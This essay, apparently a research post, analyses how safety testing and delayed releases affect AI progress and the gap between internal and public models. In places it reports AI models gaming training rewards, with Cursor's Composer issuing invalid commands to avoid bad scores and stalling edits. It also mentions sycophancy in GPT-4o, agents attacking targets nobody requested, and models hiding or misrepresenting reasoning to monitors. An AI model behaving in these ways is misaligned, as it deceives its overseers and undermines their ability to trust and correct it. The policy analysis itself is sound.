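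Cursor ran into a similar problem. Its training process threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the reward calculation. User data therefore take skilled work to interpret, and collecting more will not reliably produce a better model.

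The GPT-4o episode also supports the case for learning from release. Before launch, the model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company overruled them. Within two days of full release, something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI began returning users to the older version on 28 April. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the episode and added one afterwards. A longer testing period with the same tests would probably not have caught the fault, though more attention to the expert testers might have.

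### Staff and AI agents as a substitute for users

A large developer has thousands of employees who can use a new model while the public waits, and it can run many copies of the model on its own tasks. It can therefore learn much of what it would have learned from release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, and that the company used those failures to write new tests and improve the model. OpenAI presented this as support for iterative deployment, but it found the failures through use by its own staff, before any general release.

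GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, has described how well such a substitute can work. In 2025 it trained a model to predict a programmer's next edit. It first used changes that its own programmers had submitted for review, but the resulting model did worse than an ordinary language model because finished changes don't show the false starts and half-written lines that came before them. GitHub then recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code. A model trained on those recordings beat the ordinary models, and a small amount of good data worked better than a larger amount of carelessly collected data. Later versions learned from another AI model's scores, a method that required no users.

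GitHub still adjusted the model in response to outside developers, some of whom complained that it interrupted them too often while others wanted it to step in more. Staff at GitHub and Microsoft try out candidate models in their daily work, but GitHub makes its final choice through trials on a small share of real requests. It tested nearly 30 candidates over the summer of 2025 and found none good enough to replace the version already in use. A developer can run trials like these in a limited release before the general one, so a testing period need not cut it off from outside users completely.

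AI agents are a good substitute where a computer can check the work. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. One way to make such a task is to remove a feature from a real program that has many automatic tests, then use those tests to check whether a model has restored it. Agents are a poorer substitute for the person giving the instructions. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the programmer's computer than the programmer, and warned that models of users introduce their own errors.

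The substitute therefore works best for programming, mathematics and running experiments, because a developer's staff do this work every day and computers can check much of it. It works worst where the right answer depends on who is asking, such as how much to interrupt, when to agree, or how to talk to someone in distress. OpenAI learned from the sycophancy episode how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which its employees' use at work would hardly have shown. Staff are also a poor stand-in for criminals trying to get around safeguards, and for people whose trades or languages few employees know. Nor can staff match the volume of public use, since each member of a 5,000-person company would have to make 80,000 requests a day to equal Tab's 400 million.

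AI research consists largely of programming and experiments, so losing user data should slow the internal frontier less than it harms the product. The company in the pipeline example, which finishes a model every four months and tests each one for three, gives a rough idea of the loss. If its internal frontier rises by 30 points a year, each model is 10 points better than the last. If one of those points comes from data on how people use the previous model, the company loses up to 0.75 points per model, or about nine days of progress, because testing leaves only one of the four months to collect that data before the successor is finished. If the company never recovers those points, its pace falls by up to 7.5%. If the data arrive in time for the model after that, the company falls behind once and then keeps its old pace.

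The loss would be much larger for a developer that updated its best model continuously, as Cursor does. Cursor runs its automatic tests within each five-hour cycle. If every new version needed two weeks of testing before release, the company would collect one round of fresh user data in the time it can now collect about 67. When Jackson and colleagues described Tab in 2025, most developers still released a named model every few months and trained on fixed data or the work of paid raters, which left far more time for tests.

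## The case that the effect depends on which step testing blocks

On this view, testing slows capability progress only if it delays training or the company's own use of its models. A three-month delay to internal use may therefore slow progress more than a three-month delay to public release. This is only approximately true, because tests also use staff and computing power whenever they are run.

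### Anthropic's measures, step by step

Anthropic is a good case for comparing the steps because it has recently held back several of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning in two essays. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents, in the Hugging Face incident, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

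Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Delaying releases alone can't provide that time.

Anthropic's pause in general releases, which the November essay reported, blocks only the last step. On its own, it would widen the gap between internal and public models without directly slowing research.

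Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, and that kind of delay does affect the company's own work. OpenAI similarly paused access to its model for long tasks after internal use exposed failures. It restored partial access after making fixes, including monitoring of whole sequences of actions. How much research a company loses in such a pause depends on how much better the paused model is than the one staff go back to.

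The 14-day wait is narrower because it still lets staff use a new frontier model for work other than improving later models. Lotz reports that Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit.

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January blocks the earliest step. Amodei may postpone the run again if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, someone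 inside would probably expose it.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that the six-week postponement sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It estimates that the 14-day wait would set them back by two to four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The postponement has the smaller estimated effect even though it lasts three times as long and blocks an earlier step.

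The difference makes sense because research continues while the training run waits. A run that starts in January instead of November can use any methods Anthropic's researchers discovered in between, so the model should arrive later but be somewhat better. The 14-day wait before internal use applies to every new frontier model, and each time researchers have to work without the best model available. A delay to training therefore slows progress less than its length suggests if research continues at full speed, while a short delay to internal use can slow progress more than its length suggests if the company repeats it.

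### The wait that Amodei proposes for law

Amodei's outline for legislation also covers several steps. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Companies would have to assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. The government could stop releases, internal deployments and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

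His speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, each model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

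To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. He likens it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the reaction doesn't stop, because research continues with the best model already in use.

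A company could in principle let the 60-day waiting period pass without learning anything about the model. Other proposals tie the wait more closely to testing.

### A fixed wait before any internal use

Anna Wang proposed such a rule on 11 November 2026, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). It would work as follows:

1. Lawmakers set a minimum wait of X calendar days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.
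2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training. Before testing one, it sends an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights.
3. For the next X days the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though it may continue to train the same weights.
4. When the wait is over, staff may use the checkpoint for other work, including research.

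Any change to the weights would change their fingerprint, so the auditor could later confirm that staff were using the version the company had filed, without the company handing over the weights. The auditor would also need some view of what runs on the company's computers, because a fingerprint can't reveal secret use of a checkpoint that nobody filed.

Suppose the wait is 30 days and the developer submits a checkpoint for testing every 10 days. The first becomes available on day 30, the second on day 40 and the third on day 50, so the best model available to staff is always between 30 and 40 days old. If C(t) is again the capability of the internal frontier and X is the wait, staff work with roughly C(t − X) while training continues to produce C(t). Unlike the public's lag in the pipeline model, this lag slows the internal frontier to the extent that newer models would have made staff's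 research faster.

Wang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint too, but rejected this for two reasons. It would give developers an incentive to take out fewer checkpoints for testing. Research would also keep producing better methods that the company couldn't use until training resumed, which could then lead to a sudden jump.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. If "substantially" meant five points on some index and the last cleared model scored 100, a model scoring 103 would not have to wait, but a successor scoring 106 would, even though it was only three points better. A minimum capability level would exempt weak models, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

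Wang would also let the auditor clear one named checkpoint early to respond to a harmful model that was already causing damage. Lawmakers or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission. The standard wait might have to get longer over time, because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents take longer to appear than a wrong answer to a single question.

### A wait that starts at public release

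In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts Amodei's waiting period but would start it later. A company would first test a model, build its safeguards and release it to the public. The company could use the model to build a successor only after at least 90 days of public use.

The public version could have restrictions that the internal one lacked. In Patel's example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public. Companies could still withhold a model for as long as they liked, provided they didn't use it to build the next one.

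His main argument is that a model too risky to release is also too risky to use for building its successor. He considers recursive self-improvement the most dangerous use of a model, and he thinks that before allowing it, a company must solve all the problems of safe public release and more. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the training data of future models.

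This argument holds when the same safeguard does both jobs, as a monitor might, but it is less convincing for safeguards against hostile users. A public model has to withstand strangers who keep trying prompts to get help making a weapon, whereas a company can choose which employees use an internal model and watch what they do. A model that criminals could easily misuse could still do honest work for researchers.

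Patel also expects the internal-public gap to grow if nobody intervenes. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers and interfaces, secure its arrangements with cloud providers, deal with legal questions and train the model in skills such as designing slides. This work does little for AI research. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness as evidence that companies are shifting toward internal use of their models. The fund estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

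Under Patel's rule, each day of testing before release would also delay research with the new model by a day. If testing took d days, researchers on day t would be working with C(t − d − 90).

*Beware delaying public deployment* had already proposed that models nearly able to automate AI research be released publicly before being used for research. On 24 November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* proposed a simpler version, under which companies could use only publicly released models for research and development, with no minimum number of days. Brinton didn't think this would slow progress enough by itself, but liked that it was clear, would not badly damage revenue and would let the United States keep a lead over China.

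### A wait that lasts until the risk is acceptable

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also favours blocking internal deployment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) report that he prefers it to moving computing power away from capability research, and that he discusses it mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment.

In such a system, a company that wants to deploy a model has to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If third-party auditors examine the argument and find it unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. The delay would depend on the evidence about the model, so one with a strong case could go into use quickly and a worrying one might wait for a year.

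Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone could run such a system well today. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, even in theory, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also hold up safe models for too long.

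Even perfect judgements about deployment would not prevent some dangers. A thief could steal a model, or the methods for making one, before the company asked for permission to use it. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Rivals and foreign governments would also find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a slowdown that has already begun.

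Westover would start with a fixed lag that barred companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) suggested a lag of about nine months. Besides lengthening takeoff, it gave a second reason for the lag, which was to postpone the time when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals.

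### The rules applied to one model

Mythos is a convenient example because the dates of its first internal use and of Fable's release are both known. The table gives the earliest date on which each rule would have allowed Mythos to be used for research on its successors. It counts from Mythos's first internal use on 24 February 2026 for every rule except Patel's, for which it counts from Fable's release on 9 June.

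| Rule | Earliest research use |
|---|---|
| No wait | 24 February |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Wang's 10 to 90 days | 6 March to 25 May |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Westover's six months | 24 August |
| Patel's 90 days after release | 7 September |
| Lifland and colleagues' nine months | 24 November |

Training must have ended by 24 February, so the dates for the fixed waits could be slightly early or late depending on when the developer started counting each wait. The Patel date doesn't account for the period when Fable was off the market. It is also based on Anthropic releasing Fable on the same day, even though the rule would have given the company a strong reason to hurry. Hubinger's approach has no row because the date would depend on the risk assessment.

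These delays affect the use of one model, so they would set research as a whole back by less than their full length. Even so, Patel's 90 days become 195 in this case, more than twice the longest wait Amodei proposes as a starting point.

### Competitors who do not wait

A company that waits alone may lose its lead without slowing the field much. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought this explained why Anthropic asked for a slowdown that included itself but refused to stop alone unless it thought disaster inevitable.

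A US law could make all domestic rivals wait, but voluntary agreements are harder. In his September essay, Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and would need government support. Companies would also have to trust that their rivals were complying. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but checking what staff do with an unreleased model requires someone inside the company. This is why he called embedding evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

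A US law would not bind China, but Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they train on the outputs of American models and may steal American methods. For the same reason, Westover thinks the US lead is larger than it looks. In the November essay, Amodei argued that the US could take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this but criticises Anthropic for racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while calling for safety.

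These replies support a wait of a few months better than one of several years. Chinese companies may depend on American models for part of their progress, but they also do their own research. The longer the United States waited, the further that research could reduce its lead.

### What counts as use for research

Amodei's waiting period also depends on separating research on future models from other work, which is hard to do. Asking a new model to design a better training method is clearly research on future models. Other requests are harder to classify, such as fixing a bug in software that both researchers and customers use, summarising a paper, or making a finished model cheaper to run, since those savings could pay for more experiments. Safety research is also hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at long tasks.

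Lifland and colleagues recognise that auditors would have to identify the interactions in which AI was automating AI research. With thousands of employees and many copies of a model at work, the auditors would probably need automatic classifiers. A company could then argue about borderline cases, or divide a research project into requests that looked harmless on their own.

Wang avoids most of this problem by banning all internal use except safety testing. An auditor would only have to check whether staff were using the checkpoint for anything else. But the company would also lose the model's help with customer support, security and ordinary programming, and would have a reason to describe other work as testing. Amodei's narrower ban burdens a company less but is harder to enforce.

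### The exposure that Patel's rule creates

Patel's rule would release a powerful model to the public before its developer could use it for research. Without restrictions on the public version, any rival could use it for AI research during the 90 days in which its developer could not. Patel suggests that released models might refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to get ahead while American companies waited.

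Refusals would not stop a rival from training on the model's answers to other questions. People might also get around them, which is the same weakness that makes release dangerous. Patel would let companies take the time to build good safeguards, but his rule would keep them from using the model for research during that time. A developer that finished its tests a month early could start that research a month early, so it would have a new reason to test less. Lawmakers would need to set a minimum standard for tests before release, or the rule could weaken the testing it relies on.

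Public use could reveal faults that internal tests missed, as it did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. AdamYedidia found Patel's case convincing overall but doubted that a release without trouble would be strong evidence that a model was safe for recursive self-improvement. Customers rarely give a model the access or the tasks that a company's own researchers would, so some faults could stay hidden for all 90 days.

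### Whether the plan goes far enough

The AI Futures Project said Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but didn't go far enough. Lifland supports the risk assessments, mandatory tests and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block internal deployment and training. He also supports the waiting period but wants it to last longer than 60 to 90 days. The group's estimate of the waiting period's value is generous, because it assumes that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Lifland sees Anthropic's 14-day period partly as practice in using the method.

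The larger disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he writes little about international coordination in his essay. The AI Futures Project expects alignment to take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China would allow. It would therefore have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement during the pause. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

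The group also has doubts about relying on blocking steps. Lifland and Dean compared delaying the use of new models with capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on capability research. They judged the cap about as good or slightly better, because it would slow research immediately, while the benefits of a delay would come mostly in the long term. Leaving politics aside, they preferred to have both.

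## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

Since GPT-4, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several more models that they had before the public could use them. The table gives the reason for each wait, using the company's own explanation where it offered one. Companies rarely disclose when training ends, so the second column gives the earliest date outsiders can establish.

| Model | Existed or in internal use by | Announced | General release | Reason for the wait |
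|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | November 2023, in an early form | September 2024 | September 2024 | Secrecy |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | August 2025 | By August 2025 | Not for months | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None; selected partners only | Hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Safeguards against misuse |
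| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned | Exploratory version, never meant for release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | By 7 August 2026 | September 2026, after a limited release on 3 September | Safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | October 2026 | October 2026 | None by 24 November | Unclear |
| Anthropic's "research" version of Claude | November 2026 | November 2026 | None by 24 November | Unclear |

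Only the Mythos, Fable and Astra waits clearly had to do with safety.

### Secrecy and models that were never products

OpenAI's o1 was trained to reason at length in writing before it answers. In their Redwood Research post, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed inside the company, to o1's release in September 2024. OpenAI must have spent some of that time turning Q* into a model it could sell, so it probably had a finished o1 for less than ten months. It also had a commercial reason to keep o1 secret, because a release would have shown rivals how much a model could gain from this kind of training.

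OpenAI kept its olympiad model, which had gold-medal ability, internal when it launched GPT-5. Acharya and Delaney thought such delays were becoming more common, and not only because of tests. Google, for example, had given its engineers a coding assistant called "Gemini for Google", which was trained on the company's own data, available only to staff, and not awaiting public release.

Model 2 seems to be a similar case. When Anthropic described it in a risk report in August 2026, staff were already using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

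Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also found it plausible that Anthropic held Model 2 back because it was too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals. Anthropic has acknowledged the last worry about another model, Fable 5, which it released with filters against requests for help with frontier AI development because it feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. That doesn't prove it held Model 2 back for the same reason, but a company can have several reasons for withholding a model and publish only one.

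Neither company has explained why it kept the models behind the autumn 2026 mathematics results internal. One was the "research" version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A model built for research may need substantial work before it is a product, even if it passes every safety test.

### Claude Mythos

The wait for Mythos is the best documented. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic arranged a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely. The company had never done this before and wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

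In tests, Mythos found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few partners for cyber defence. It announced this on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Some of that time probably went into further training, since staff had started with an early version.

Anthropic made a model in this class generally available 63 days later, on 9 June, when it launched Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that it was the first widespread release from a significantly more powerful class of models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a new model that the company gave to trusted partners on the same day with some of the safeguards lifted. Since Fable 5 was a new model rather than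 the February model with filters added, the 105 days from 24 February to 9 June measure how long the public waited for that level of capability, not how long Anthropic held back one finished model.

US export controls then took both models off the market temporarily. After they returned, Anthropic brought out Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards in the new public version.

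### How much of the Mythos wait was for safety

Anthropic attributed the wait for Fable to safeguards. In April it said it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse, and by June it considered its new classifiers strong enough. When the classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on every type of request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

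The 105 days are an upper limit on how much of the wait safety caused, because other things also changed during those months. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, and its unfiltered version was comparable or somewhat stronger at most tasks. Anthropic also lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, so it planned to include Fable in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. If the classifiers had been ready in April, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview, but at more than twice the price and probably to fewer people.

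To release Fable sooner, Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate users. Developers can often shorten testing this way, because a crude filter takes less time to build than a precise one.

But crude filters leave part of the gap in place after a release. More than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions customers got essentially the full model. In hacking, however, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8, so the best hacking ability available to the public barely improved in June, while Anthropic's staff and partners still had a much stronger model.

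*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic also judged catastrophic risks from Mythos to be low, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for such risks, did not require it to withhold the model. The paper and Anthropic disagree about whether a wave of serious but survivable cyberattacks would be bad enough to justify delaying release.

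The safety review delayed access for Anthropic's staff by one day, while the public waited 105 days, at least partly for safety reasons.

### GPT-6 Astra

The wait for OpenAI's Astra was shorter but affected the developer much more. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards.

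The release began two days later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI started with businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities, much as Anthropic had with Mythos. OpenAI planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The limited release came 27 days after the first public warning.

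During those weeks, OpenAI's staff could not use Astra freely either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that each Astra model had to pass before the company could use it widely as an internal coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use. In mid-August, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

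OpenAI's conclusion about Astra was only one cause of these measures, because the company had already begun tightening its controls after the Hugging Face incident. But the measures delayed internal work as well as release, so the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models grew by less than the public's wait. Astra is therefore a better example than Mythos for the view that safety work slows the developer.

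### The trend towards faster releases

Before 2026, the wait between training a model and releasing it had been getting shorter. GPT-4 came out about seven months after its pretraining ended. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

When the wait before release shrinks, public models make progress look faster than it is. In the pipeline model, d′ is the rate at which the wait lengthens, so a shrinking wait makes it negative. If the whole wait fell from seven months to one over two years, d′ would be −6/24, or −0.25, and public models would improve 25% faster than internal ones during that time. That could explain part of the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI found in public models from April 2024, but far from all of it.

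Buck and Anders think that companies now generally release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, mainly because of competition. The lead OpenAI had after launching ChatGPT has shrunk, and they doubt that it could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

Buck guesses that a leading company employee's private information is worth about as much as knowing now what well-connected outsiders will know 2.5 months later. This was close to the median answer of the company staff he asked, although he had not done a proper survey. The figure covers much more than the abilities of new models, and Buck thinks the most valuable inside information is about how companies align their models and prevent misuse. The 2.5 months is therefore not an estimate of how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

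The post appeared after Mythos was announced but before Fable was released. Buck and Anders mentioned Mythos only in a footnote, where they pointed out that outsiders at least got its test results soon after internal use began. Their view still fits ordinary releases, but it fits less well when a new model has a dangerous ability that the previous one lacked. Mythos and Astra both had such an ability, and each company held its model back despite strong competition.

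They also expected the trend to reverse if one company pulled ahead, for instance because its AI was speeding up its research. A company with a secure lead would have less reason to release its best model, and the products it sold could fall further behind the models it used internally.

### The gap in capability

Model 2 clearly leads Anthropic's other models on CoBench, a benchmark of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that its staff have since solved. A model's score is the share of problems for which it finds the underlying cause. According to Mowshowitz's account of the risk report, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

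The lead over Mythos Preview is 8 points, but this is probably exaggerated because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, which lowers that model's score in particular. Mythos 5 is a better comparison for the gap between internal and public models because it has the same weights as Fable 5. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which is 36% of the distance from Mythos 5's score to 85%.

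The practical gap was even wider for outside AI researchers. When they asked Fable for help with work such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, its filters passed the request to an Opus model. Anthropic's own staff did not have this restriction on their research.

Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, as Anthropic calculates it. That is 19 days of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year, or 35 days at the older pace of about 15.5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model's capabilities, because Anthropic had no reason to give an internal research tool the wide range of skills that customers want.

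Mythos had a much larger lead when it entered internal use. On Anthropic's graph of the same index, Opus 4.6, released earlier that month, scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Those 8 points equal about six months of progress at the older pace or a little over three at the newer one. The newer pace includes the jump to Mythos, so the older one gives a better idea of how unusual the gap was. The gap had narrowed by June because Anthropic had released better Opus models.

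The gap can be several months of progress just after a breakthrough and only a few weeks at other times. It can also be small on a general index but large in the work a company most wants its AI to do. An average of the waits in the table would hide both kinds of variation.

Even if a company never releases a model, the gap can close when another company releases a better one. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If Astra also surpassed Model 2, the public had access to a better model within two or three months of 15 July, the cutoff date for the risk report's coverage of Anthropic's models.

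### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

A November 2026 Axios report suggested that the gap might soon grow much larger. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) wrote that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

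Her sources gave two main reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning. Some had hidden it entirely or written a misleading account to satisfy the people and programs monitoring them. A developer that can't trust a model's account of its reasoning will find it harder to decide that a test result is good enough for release.

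Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Outsiders might still benefit through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics or business. Others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. If public models stopped improving while internal ones kept gaining 29 points a year, the gap would grow by 14.5 points in six months, nearly twice the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. If the companies stopped training but kept releasing models as they became safe enough, the gap would shrink.

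Two dozen sources is a large number for such a story, but nearly all are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had worked with the models and how many had only heard about them. Mills did not report any test scores or what share of employees held these views. People who worry about safety may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist.

Other evidence supports some of the account. The mathematics results show that both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models with remarkable abilities. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

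The claim that unreleased models are *far* more powerful is harder to assess. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports it better than Model 2's lead of 1.5 points does, but Model 2 was already in use by July, and the companies may have built much stronger models since then. The report is good evidence of a serious debate inside both companies but weaker evidence of the size of the gap. Neither company had committed to keeping its best models internal permanently.

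### What outsiders cannot see

The record includes only models that companies chose to reveal or that someone leaked. OpenAI could have had a model better than o1 in 2024 and abandoned it without telling anyone. The record may also make the wait between training and release look longer than it usually is, because a short wait, such as two weeks, attracts no attention.

Disclosures also arrive late. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, but the report covered its models only up to 15 July, so outsiders learned how far ahead Anthropic had been in July and could only guess at its lead in August. If internal models improve by 29 points a year, they would gain about 2.4 points in that month, which is more than Model 2's lead on the index.

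Outside readers also can't check most of the scores, and have to trust Anthropic's choice of problems, its marking of the answers and its decisions about what to leave out. CoBench consists of the company's own problems, and Anthropic's version of the capability index relies partly on internal tests. The company also redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview, although it let technical employees see the missing text and planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

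Even the developer may not know exactly how far ahead its best model is. In the August report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments for earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. It had assessed Mythos Preview based partly on trends in past scores and on staff opinions about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and acknowledged that these opinions were subjective and not necessarily reliable.

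## What a delayed release does to revenue and to rivals

While a model waits for general release, its developer can't sell it to the public. Lower sales leave the company less money for computing, so it runs fewer experiments and trains smaller models than it otherwise would. A delay can therefore slow the developer even if its staff use the model from the first day. But this happens only if the company depends on sales to pay for computing, and the leading developers have also raised enormous sums from investors.

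### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

The fullest account of either Anthropic's or OpenAI's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so most public figures on its finances come from journalists with sources among its investors and staff.

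| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1bn | $4.6bn |
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $6.7bn | $11.6bn |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10bn | $17bn |
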